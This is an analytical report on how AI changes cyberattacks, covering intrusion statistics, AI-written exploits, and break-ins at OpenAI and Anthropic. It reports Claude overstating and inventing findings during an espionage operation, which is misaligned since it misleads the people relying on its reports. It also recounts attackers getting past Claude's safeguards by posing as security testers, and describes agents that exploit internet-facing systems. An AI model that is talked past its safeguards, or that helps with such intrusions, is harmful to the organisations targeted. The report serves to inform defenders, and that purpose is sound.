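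Including Pedhapati's labour, the exercise cost about $6,283, according to Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283*. That is within the budget of RAND's lone professional but well beyond that of the amateur, who also couldn't have supplied the 20 hours of guidance. The figure excludes the cost of finding a flaw, because the exercise began with a known one. Nobody measured how long Pedhapati would have needed without AI, so the exercise doesn't show how much AI saved.

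Hacktron reports that a colleague later used the same approach on a real company, PostHog, which makes software for analysing how people use websites and apps. With Claude's help and a different known browser flaw, the colleague got into PostHog's live systems in about 36 hours. PostHog's security team found out when the colleague's draft report, which contained some of the company's secrets, set off an automatic scanner on another website.

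### Who gains more from the search

One argument that defenders gain more is that developers can search new code before release and fix flaws before attackers can use them. AISLE found six further flaws in OpenSSL this way, and Chrome's automatic checks blocked more than 20 flaws in May 2026. Makers of closed-source software also have the source code, which most attackers lack. And one repair can protect millions of users, including from attackers who had already found the flaw, as in the SQLite case.

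Carlini and colleagues recall that people worried fuzzers would help attackers. Attackers did use them, but fuzzing became a routine part of defence. They expect AI to favour defenders in the long run too, after a difficult transition.

A repair doesn't protect users until it is installed on their machines. Chrome has one of the fastest update systems in the industry, yet Google's account shows delays in finding a flaw, assessing and repairing it, releasing a new version and getting users to restart the browser. Chrome's code is public, so attackers can study a repair as soon as it appears there. An ordinary change takes weeks to reach most users, so Google copies serious security repairs straight into the current version. Google says it takes one to two days to go from assessment to release, but people then put off restarting their browsers. Google is testing two security releases a week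 and working on ways to update Chrome without a restart.

Other companies can add months to the time a repair takes to reach users. Discord's engine was out of date because software that contains a copy of Chrome's engine gets a repair only when its own maker adopts it. Repairs can also be missed within a single project. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses security fixes that developers had added to a project's main code but not to the versions people use. Finding such gaps used to be very hard, and AI has made it easy.

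Every published repair lets attackers locate the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. They have long done this, but turning a flaw into an exploit took skill and time. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Even before a repair is released, a public discussion or a half-finished change may reveal enough to exploit the flaw. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such clues into exploits, so developers gain less from keeping a flaw secret while they prepare a fix.

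Defenders also have to find nearly every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose, in an invented example, that a program has 50 flaws that would each let an attacker in. The developer finds and fixes 90 percent of them, and the attacker has a 20 percent chance of finding each one that remains. The chance that the developer misses a given flaw and the attacker finds it is then 2 percent, so the attacker finds at least one unfixed flaw with a probability of 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. If the developer fixes 99 percent of the flaws, that probability falls to about 10 percent.

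This treats the two searches as independent. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, so the developer's repairs will remove more of what the attacker would have found. The evidence is mixed. Maintainers now receive many duplicate reports, and Garrity found 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. But different tools also find different flaws. By mid-June 2026, reviews of curl with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had each found one confirmed vulnerability, and AISLE then found several more.

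Google is well placed to gain from AI bug finding because it controls its code, its developers and its updates. A volunteer project with a hundred unread reports will find it harder to benefit, as will the companies that depend on it. An AI developer is in between, because it can search its own code and update its own machines quickly but has to wait for other companies and volunteers to fix much of the software it runs.

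### False reports, then too many true ones

AI caused problems for volunteers who maintain open-source software even before it was good at finding flaws. People hoping for a reward asked chatbots to find flaws and submitted whatever came back. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, has shown one such report in which the faulty function, the crash and the technical evidence were all invented. Volunteers could still spend time disproving each report. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

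Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that the false reports were no longer a problem, but that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. About 15 or 16 percent described real vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's summary of the post. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day. Stenberg, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), described the reports as better than ever and the workload as the heaviest he had known.

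The most common mistake AI tools make now is to report an ordinary bug as a security flaw. In one set of 45 AI findings, Stenberg counted five vulnerabilities, 36 plain bugs, three that were not bugs and one that was completely wrong. The advice in that last finding would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. AI is good at finding faults in code but weaker at judging whether an attacker could gain anything from them.

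A true report can take more work than an invented one. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) puts the effort at hours to days per report, most of it spent understanding the problem rather than fixing it. The same slides quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would have taken $128,000 worth of an engineer's time.

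Some companies now do this review before contacting maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Anthropic does something similar, but some maintainers have still asked it to slow down.

This problem is smaller for attackers, who can discard any finding they can't quickly turn into an exploit. Maintainers have to consider every plausible report because ignoring a real flaw could harm users.

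### Flaws that let an outsider in

Most of the flaws in these totals would not get an outsider into an AI developer's systems. For example, only an intruder who already has some access to a machine could use the Linux flaws that OpenAI found. By November, Anthropic had listed public vulnerability records for more than 90 flaws. Twelve of these were in the office suite LibreOffice, where an attacker would normally have to persuade somebody to open a document. Stenberg also finds that newly reported flaws in curl tend to be less serious than earlier ones.

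The flaws that matter most for first entry are in software that accepts connections from the internet, such as web servers, mail servers and edge devices. Anthropic's list includes some of these, including one that let outsiders make themselves administrators of a workplace chat server. It is less certain that AI can find flaws in edge devices, because their code is usually secret. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs, and that it found flaws in closed-source browsers, operating systems and phones this way. They don't mention edge devices, but keeping code secret seems to protect software less than it did during DARPA's contest.

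Flaws in widely used business software matter too, even when attackers cannot reach the software directly from the internet. If an employee clicks a phishing link, a browser exploit can give the attacker a foothold without the employee entering a password, so phishing-resistant login would not stop it. The attacker would also have to get past the browser's protections, and the browser would have to lack the latest security updates unless the flaw was a zero-day. At the click rates in the phishing trials, persuading someone to click would be easier than meeting these conditions.

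RAND's low score for amateurs with zero-days already looks doubtful when the amateurs have a model like Mythos Preview. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked it one evening to find a flaw that would let them run code on another machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. But they did not have to pay for the model or get past any safeguards against misuse, and Anthropic has not published how many such requests failed. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models this capable to become widely available within six to twelve months.

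## What reports on real attackers show

The experiments and the DARPA contest show what attackers could do with AI, but investigators have to reconstruct real break-ins to learn what attackers have done. If AI had already made one method of breaking in much easier, that method should account for a growing share of intrusions.

### How intrusions began in 2025

Mandiant, which Google owns, investigates break-ins for the organisations affected. Its report *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of this work in 2025. The report's percentages cover only intrusions whose starting point Mandiant could identify. The last column covers break-ins to cloud services, the computing and storage that organisations rent from others.

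| How the attacker got in | All intrusions, 2025 | Cloud intrusions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a software flaw | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% |
| Took over another attacker's foothold | 10% | Under "other" |
| Stolen passwords and other login details | 9% | 16% |
| Malicious or compromised websites | 8% | Under "other" |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |
| Insiders | 6% | 14% |
| Break-in at a third party | 5% | 17% |
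| Other | 13% | 9% |

Exploited flaws were the most common way in for the sixth year running, starting about twice as many intrusions as voice and email phishing combined. In the cloud, however, 38 percent of intrusions started with one of the two kinds of phishing and only 6 percent with an exploited flaw. AI developers do much of their work in the cloud, so the cloud figures in the last column may describe their risks better. The insiders were mostly North Korean remote workers.

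In Mandiant's figures, email phishing fell from 22 percent of intrusions in 2022 to 14 percent in 2024 and 6 percent in 2025. Language models spread during those years, and in the phishing trials they made tailored emails far cheaper. If that had given attackers a large advantage, email's share should have risen. The figures don't rule out a smaller advantage, because a share can fall while the number of attacks grows. Mandiant also attributes an intrusion to stolen passwords when the first trace is a login with valid details, so some of those intrusions may have begun with a phishing email that nobody noticed. But the share attributed to stolen passwords also fell, from 16 percent in 2024 to 9 percent in 2025.

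Voice phishing became the second most common route in 2025. Mandiant defines it as involving a live person who steers the conversation, so fully automated callers do not explain the rise. The callers may have used cloned voices, but the help-desk attacks on British retailers show that attackers can succeed without them.

The share of intrusions that began with access gained by another attacker rose from 8 to 10 percent. In some cases, the first attacker handed over the access in under 30 seconds. This is consistent with brokers selling access to other attackers.

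The telecommunications company Verizon publishes a similar report based on a much larger and more varied sample. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) dates these breaches to between November 2024 and October 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that the data come from Verizon itself, incident responders, police and other companies. Attackers began 31 percent of the breaches by exploiting flaws, up from 20 percent in the previous edition. Exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years.

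The two reports give similar figures for the latest share but differ on earlier years, since flaws had already led Mandiant's list for years. The difference probably comes from their samples. Organisations tend to hire Mandiant after a serious intrusion, while Verizon pools cases from many contributors, and its mix of contributors can change from year to year.

Verizon's researchers attributed the increase more to organisations falling behind with repairs than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), although Verizon (2026) announced it as a finding about "an AI world". Organisations had repaired more flaws than before but still fell further behind.

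Attackers could also exploit new flaws well before AI was good at it. The three flaws Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 were zero-days in internet-facing business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before a patch existed, and six more did afterwards. In the SAP intrusions Mandiant investigated, the attackers got a foothold and looked around, but went no further.

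Mandiant concluded that most successful intrusions in 2025 still resulted from human mistakes and poorly maintained systems, and that AI did not directly cause the year's breaches. Attackers did use AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware. Some also used it after breaking in. One piece of malware looked for AI tools already installed on the victim's machine and used them to search for files that could contain login details.

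Both reports cover periods that ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so they provide a baseline for any change that models good at writing exploits have caused.

### A zero-day that Google attributes to AI

In May 2026 Google's threat intelligence staff reported the first zero-day exploit that they believed an attacker had developed with AI. A criminal group had found a flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems and planned to use it against many organisations at once, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. Google did not name the tool.

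The flaw let an attacker skip the second step of a two-step login, such as a code sent to a phone. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* describes it as a mistake in the program's logic, a built-in assumption about what to trust. Ordinary automated tools might miss such a mistake because it does not crash the program. Language models are better suited to finding it because they can read code for its meaning. This makes Google's belief plausible, but skilled people find such flaws too.

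According to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026), Google did not know which model the criminals had used but did not think it was its own model, Gemini. Google therefore had no record of their requests and must have relied on indirect evidence, such as the exploit itself. That evidence can suggest that AI helped, but it can hardly show how much, or whether the criminals could have succeeded without AI.

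The planned mass attack apparently did not happen. The Next Web credits Google with stopping it, while HotHardware reports the more cautious claim that Google's discovery "may have prevented" it. Even a successful exploit would not have been enough to get into every organisation that used the tool. An attacker who skips the second step of a login normally still has to complete the first, so the attackers would presumably have needed passwords as well.

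### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gave the first detailed account of AI carrying out most of a real operation. According to a summary by the American law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic said a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, the AI model Anthropic develops, as an agent to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that the attackers got past its safeguards by pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defences.

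Qasim (2025) reports in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the attackers got into only a small number of the targets. Such a campaign can still succeed with a low success rate, because one entry into a government agency could be worth many failed attempts. Without a comparison with the same group working by hand, nobody can tell whether AI raised or lowered the group's chances against each target.

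The clearest gain was in labour. If Claude did 80 percent of the work, the same staff could run five times as many operations, or ten times as many if it did 90 percent, assuming the remaining work took as long as before. Claude also created extra work by overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. For example, Anthropic reported that login details Claude claimed to have obtained did not work.

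Outside security researchers criticised the report for leaving out technical traces of the attack, such as internet addresses, that other defenders could have checked. Some also doubted that Claude had worked so independently. Only Anthropic saw both the requests and the model's replies, so outsiders have to trust its estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The estimate also depends on what counts as work, since choosing a target may take a person five minutes but matter more than hours of automated searching.

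If the attribution to China is right, these attackers already ranked near the top of RAND's scale, and AI mainly let them do more with their budget.

### The rise in autumn 2026

Reports of AI-assisted attacks became much more common in the autumn of 2026. In June, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned that AI would transform hacking within months. On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, although software companies were finding and fixing far more of them.

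Three weeks later, three NCSC officials wrote that they had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software made for testing an organisation's own defences, in which an AI model chooses and runs the hacking tools. The software tried to find and exploit weaknesses in everything a target had exposed to the internet. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the results ranged from outages to compromised systems. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks left a foothold that a person or an agent could use later.

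None of the weaknesses was new. The officials thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks, and that the tools the agents ran offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that they still credited the software with "an uplift in capability", because it works faster than a person, searches exhaustively, learns immediately from failure and costs little. A hacking tool may have been free for years, but somebody still had to know which one to use and what to do with the result, and the agent now supplies that knowledge.

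An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina shows how little an attacker may need to do. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said the attacker picked the target and asked a model to find a way in, without explaining how to look for one. After 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a common type of website flaw. Loui also thinks older open models are good enough for many attackers, because their safeguards are easy to overcome.

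The most widely used of these programs was ARTEX, an open-source tool. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints a November alert in which the FBI warned that criminals and other attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining extensive permissions in under three hours. Attackers used ARTEX to steal information that South Korean financial institutions held about some 67,000 people. In another case, they compromised a backup service and tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. The alert does not give the number of successful sign-ins.

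ARTEX's developer withdrew it in October, but copies and a paid version remained available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 control panels for it exposed online. Some may belong to people testing their own systems, so the count is a poor estimate of the number of attackers, but it does show that withdrawing a program has little effect once thousands of people can copy it.

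On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted organisations worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). It did not identify the attackers or announce arrests. That week the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, but gave no figure. Skinner also reports that American agencies had suffered widespread outages in the preceding weeks, and that officials blamed technical problems for most of them. A rise in disruption is therefore not a good measure of a rise in attacks.

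### Japan's count

Japan has published some of the few actual counts. Its privacy regulator collects reports of data leaks from businesses other than financial and telecommunications firms. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the number of reports that involved unauthorised access. The averages below are calculated from those numbers.

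| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

By September, the daily rate was already three times the previous year's, and it then rose fivefold in October. The total of 260 million people counted as affected since April is about twice Japan's population because the regulator counts a person once for each leak.

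The number of reports can differ from the number of attacks. Companies report a leak when they discover it, so some of October's reports may concern earlier break-ins, and heavy news coverage may have prompted companies to check their systems. One break-in at a supplier can also lead many of its customers to file reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a rise in leaks of this kind. These effects make the number of attackers harder to estimate, but they are unlikely to account for the whole increase.

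The regulator's count does not record whether attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. The timing supports this, since the British and American warnings describe the same months. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* suggests more specifically that AI removed a language barrier that had made Japanese companies hard targets for foreigners. AI would then have helped attackers who were already skilled to target Japan. But language matters most for deceiving employees, and several of the companies that reported leaks in late October described unauthorised access to websites or other systems.

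### How investigators know that AI was used

An AI developer can read the requests that attackers send to its own models, but it learns nothing about attacks that use another company's model. An open model running on the attacker's own computer leaves no record with any company. In those cases investigators must infer the use of AI from the speed of an attack, from code left behind, or from traces of a known program, which are the firmest evidence. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI's December warning listed 102 internet addresses and signs that defenders can use to recognise ARTEX.

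A criminal who uses AI to write a convincing phishing email and then logs in with the stolen password may leave no sign of AI. But attackers have used automated scanners for decades, so a fast, repetitive attack does not prove that a language model was involved.

The attacks in the autumn reports were also the easiest to detect. The NCSC officials found that these programs generate a lot of suspicious traffic, which helps defenders notice them, but warned that future versions might generate less. A careful attacker using AI to make fewer mistakes would be less likely to appear in the reports.

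Reports on real attackers are especially likely to miss successful spies. In the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time between break-in and discovery was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). These medians exclude intrusions that nobody ever discovers, so the typical successful spy may stay hidden much longer.

Most of the companies that publish these reports sell protection against the attacks they describe. Google and Anthropic also sell AI, so a report that a model carried out most of an espionage campaign is both a warning and an advertisement for the model's abilities. Mandiant's view that AI did not directly cause the breaches of 2025 is more credible because blaming AI would have been better for selling security services. Government agencies have less to sell, but they want organisations to fix their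 systems and may stress the cases that help persuade them to do so.

### New attackers or busier ones

The autumn rise could mean that AI has given unskilled people access they could not get before, or that existing attackers are making more attempts. Either could explain a fivefold increase in Japanese reports.

The FBI favours the first explanation, at least in part. It said in its November alert that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many organisations at once. But the alert doesn't describe the skills of the people who did so, and the FBI has found both criminals and state-sponsored groups using the program. The skill of the attacker in Argentina is also unknown. The crude instructions prove that the attacker needed little skill, but an expert in a hurry might have written them too.

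The better-documented cases fit the second explanation. The espionage group in Anthropic's report was state-backed, and CrowdStrike observed dozens of groups increasingly leaving decisions to AI. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals. But this evidence is biased towards existing groups, because investigators can more easily recognise a group they already follow than establish that an unknown attacker is a beginner.

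AI has probably done both, though against different kinds of target. It now takes very little skill to break into an organisation that has left a known flaw unrepaired, which an amateur often couldn't have done in 2024. The NCSC had earlier predicted more attacks of this kind by 2027. None of the autumn reports shows an amateur using AI to break into a well-maintained company of their choice.

An AI developer that repairs its systems quickly would therefore be a poor target for most of the attacks the NCSC saw. It would still have to find its own mistakes before attackers do. The officials warned that agents can find in minutes a forgotten login key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The attackers were also using cheap models that were far from the best available. On 1 December the NCSC reported "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest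 hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that nobody had planted a flaw in the test network. If attackers get models this capable, repairing known flaws will no longer be enough to keep amateurs out.

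## Break-ins at AI developers

Two small security companies gained access to systems at leading AI developers in 2026, with AI doing much of the technical work. In July, three researchers reached an internal code repository at OpenAI. In October, a startup's agents reached sales and personnel systems at Anthropic. Each company told the developer what it had done. Earlier intruders had reached OpenAI's messages, customer data and code without any known help from AI.

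### Messages, phishing and infected software

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details from employees' discussions of the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the core code, according to 21CTO's *Did a Hacker Breach OpenAI’s Internal AI Discussions?*, which summarises a *New York Times* report of July 2024. The *Times* reported that OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

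The messages could have been valuable in themselves. In its work on algorithmic insights, RAND treats research know-how as a separate target from model weights, and employees discuss new ideas long before publishing them, if they publish them at all. A rival could use such discussions to train its own model, but not to run OpenAI's.

OpenAI reported in October 2024 that SweetSpecter, a group it suspected of working from China, had sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees that year. The group posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and emailed malware to work and personal addresses. OpenAI's defences stopped the emails before they reached work inboxes. The security company Proofpoint had already described what was probably the same campaign. It counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation.

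With so few targets, using AI to write the emails would have made little difference. Heiding and colleagues took 34 minutes per email when working manually, and at that rate a person could have researched and written ten in under six hours. The attackers used ChatGPT for other tasks, such as researching software flaws, but OpenAI concluded that this gave them only limited help.

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that anyone could access over the internet without a password. It contained chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company.

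In November 2025 attackers got into Mixpanel, a supplier that measured how people used OpenAI's website for software developers, and copied the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some OpenAI customers. OpenAI said the attackers had not entered its own systems or taken passwords, keys or chats, and it stopped using Mixpanel. Mixpanel had noticed the attack on 9 November but did not give OpenAI a copy of the affected data until 25 November, so for more than two weeks OpenAI could not know whose details the attackers had.

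In 2026, malware hidden in open-source software reached two OpenAI employees' devices and some of the company's code repositories. Such malware can infect anyone who installs the software, so the attackers may not have been targeting OpenAI. They still seem to have got further into the company than the phishing group that had targeted individual employees.

### Three researchers, Claude and OpenAI's code

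The three researchers who got into OpenAI in July 2026 work for Hacktron, a small Indian security company, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They are Harsh Jaiswal, Rahul Maini and Mohan Pedhapati, Hacktron's technical chief, who had earlier used Claude to write an exploit for the outdated browser engine in Discord's desktop app.

According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), a team of researchers began an operation against OpenAI on 23 July, starting with its public help forum. They took over the forum's server through a flaw in the forum software, which another company makes. A separate flaw in OpenAI's own sign-in system then gave them access to the ChatGPT accounts of people who used the forum, including some OpenAI employees. One employee had connected OpenAI's private code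 to Codex, the company's coding agent, so the team could reach the code through that employee's account.

The researchers proved it by having Codex propose a harmless change in OpenAI's main code repository. They then stopped, without examining the code, and updated the report they had already sent to OpenAI.

Claude's main contribution was the exploit. Bradbury (2026) reports in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* that the team found the flaw in the supplier's software with Claude Opus 4.8, but couldn't get a reliable exploit from it. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the team used it to get a working exploit overnight. The researchers went from the supplier's flaw to OpenAI's repository in less than 72 hours.

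This is a rare case of the same people attacking the same flaw with two models, but the comparison was not fair. Opus 5 came out on 24 July, according to *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*, an article by 李 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. If the work began on the 23rd, the older model had only about a day. The researchers also knew more about the flaw by the time they tried the newer model. The result fits Anthropic's Firefox experiment, in which Mythos Preview produced far more working exploits than an older model. Unlike Opus 5, which was a commercial release, Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations.

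Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the team spent less than $3,000 on model use. Three people worked for three days, and those nine days of labour would have cost more than the model at Western rates. RAND allots a lone professional several weeks and $10,000, which would have been enough for the work and the model use, but one person might not have had all three researchers' skills.

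The bill was less than seven times $439, which Darkweb IQ gives as the average price of a foothold bought from a broker. For that money and their own labour, the researchers reached staff accounts at a company they had chosen. Neither figure includes the cost of unsuccessful searches. Bradbury writes that the team began looking for flaws at frontier developers a few months before publishing its account in mid-September, so it may have spent time on other targets first.

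OpenAI seems to have learned of the break-in from the researchers, since neither The Express Tribune nor Kanchwala mentions an earlier alarm. In a post quoted by Kanchwala, one of the researchers says OpenAI fixed the sign-in flaw about 14 hours after the first report. Discourse, which makes the forum software, received a report on a Saturday and had a fix on the Monday. Both companies responded quickly, but a thief would not have reported the flaws and would have kept the access until somebody noticed.

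OpenAI paid the team $6,500 for the sign-in flaw. Its reward programme did not cover testing of the forum software. After paying for the model, the three researchers had at least $3,500 to share. Peter Williams, the defence contractor's manager, had received up to about $160,000 for each exploit component he sold to a Russian broker. The reward alone would therefore not have stopped a greedy researcher from selling the flaw, though Hacktron also gained a great deal of publicity.

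Sources differ on how many employees' accounts the team took over. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026) reports several, while Bradbury mentions only one. The team may have taken over several but used one to reach the code.

It is also uncertain what a thief could have found. The Express Tribune describes the repository as holding the core source code for all of OpenAI's AI systems, but the researchers did not look at its contents. 李 writes that they could have read private code and submitted changes to it. Proposed changes usually need someone else's approval, so read access would have been more useful to a thief.

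### Who deserves the credit, or the blame

In *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, Trent (2026) argues that most headlines gave the AI too much credit. People chose the target and found the weak spot, and a flaw in OpenAI's own sign-in system made it possible to get from the forum to the code. A fix for the supplier's flaw already existed, but its developers had not labelled it as a security fix, and the forum's version did not yet include it. Trent thinks a competent security programme should have prevented all this.

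Trent is right about the sign-in flaw. Without it, the exploit would have given the team control of a help forum and perhaps nothing else. An attacker could have learned something from the forum's data or used it to deceive employees, but would have been far from reaching OpenAI's code.

The criticism of the missing fix is less fair. Installing its suppliers' security updates would not have been enough, because the fix had not reached the version OpenAI was using. OpenAI would have had to search its suppliers' software for overlooked fixes, which was very hard until AI made it easy. OpenAI was better placed than most companies to do this because it develops AI, but it would have had to consider a help forum worth the effort.

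Trent also gives too little weight to the exploit. Turning this kind of flaw into a reliable exploit used to take a specialist days or weeks, and the team had been stuck on this step. The researchers' judgement and the model's work were both necessary, so it makes little sense to credit only one of them.

The case also depended on AI in a way unrelated to the attackers' skill. When an employee connects an AI agent to the company's code, email and messages, an intruder who takes over the employee's account gets access to all of them. 李 lists GitHub, Slack, Outlook, Gmail and Google Drive among the services that such accounts may connect to, and recommends protecting the accounts almost as strictly as administrators' accounts. AI developers probably use agents more heavily than most companies do, so a single stolen account may give an intruder more access there than elsewhere.

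### Cathedral's agents at Anthropic

Cathedral, a startup only a few months old, carried out the second break-in. Its founders are former members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's disbanded cost-cutting office in the US government. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Cathedral has raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion and works for at least three federal agencies.

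The *Washington Post* first reported the break-in at Anthropic on 26 October 2026, after reviewing Cathedral's report. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), Cathedral's agents got in through flaws in third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. The agents had been running for less than 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and workplace messages on Slack.

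Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had got in but said it had reached only a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. It said its source code, model weights and users' conversations with Claude were safe. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic shut off the access the same day. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

This case is more reassuring than OpenAI's because of the monitoring, though it is unclear by how much. Anthropic said it had noticed "some" of the activity, but the agents had reached salary information and internal messages by the time it cut them off. A thief who wanted only that information would have had time to copy at least part of it.

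The two companies also give different impressions of how hard the break-in was. According to Tangermann, Anthropic said that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, then gave up and attacked the business software instead. Cathedral's figure of 12 hours is compatible with this if it covers only the attempt that worked. The longer period would be a better estimate of how long a similar attack would take, though it still leaves out the time Cathedral spent building its agents. Cathedral's spending is not public, so the operation can't be placed on RAND's scale by cost.

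Cathedral's agents appear to have worked more independently than Claude did for Hacktron. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) credits them with finding the paths into Anthropic's systems. But people at Cathedral built the agents and chose Anthropic as the target. These people may also have decided to give up on Anthropic's own software and try its suppliers' software instead, which was possibly the most important decision in the operation.

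An unnamed Trump administration official told the *Post* that if such a new company could do this, China might not be far behind. The inference is odd, because RAND's experts had already given leading state operations more than an 80 percent chance of compromising services that an average technology company uses. Cathedral's success is better evidence of what smaller groups can now do than of what China can do. Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the national-security implications.

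Details of salaries and job offers could help an intruder deceive people, though they are no use for running a model. Meeting transcripts and personnel records would supply the kind of inside knowledge that helped the callers who targeted Retool and the Co-op. Messages might also contain passwords or links that employees should not have shared. An intruder who reached only these systems could be better prepared for a second attempt.

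### Six attempts compared

The table covers the attempts to break into OpenAI and Anthropic that have been described publicly, at least in outline. Where the entry is "none known", AI may still have helped without anyone noticing or reporting it.

| Target and date | Known effort | AI's part | Reached | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Not public | None known | Employees' discussions of the technology | A newspaper report more than a year later |
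| OpenAI, 2024 | Emails to fewer than ten people, probably | Background research with ChatGPT | No known access | OpenAI's own report |
| OpenAI's data at Mixpanel, November 2025 | Not public | None known | Customers' contact details | Mixpanel told OpenAI, which told customers |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Not public | None known | Two employees' devices and some code repositories | OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Three people, under 72 hours, under $3,000 in model use | Found a flaw and wrote the exploit | Staff accounts and access to the main code repository | The intruders reported it |
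| Anthropic, October 2026 | Under 12 hours for the agents, reportedly after days of failure | Agents found the way in | Sales, HR and IT systems | Monitoring flagged some activity, and the intruders reported it |

The attempts in which AI did much of the work are not clearly the most damaging. The infected open-source software also reached code repositories, and the 2023 hacker took research discussions that were probably worth more to a rival than Anthropic's sales records. The two recent cases took notably little time and few people, but it is unknown whether the earlier intruders worked any harder.

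### Suppliers as the weak point

Four of the six attempts involved software or systems that belonged to a third party. Mandiant's figures are much lower, with break-ins at third parties starting 5 percent of all intrusions and 17 percent of cloud intrusions. But Mandiant would probably have counted Hacktron's and Cathedral's entries as exploited flaws, because the intruders attacked a supplier's product that the developer was using, rather than the supplier itself. Six cases are also too few for a meaningful percentage.

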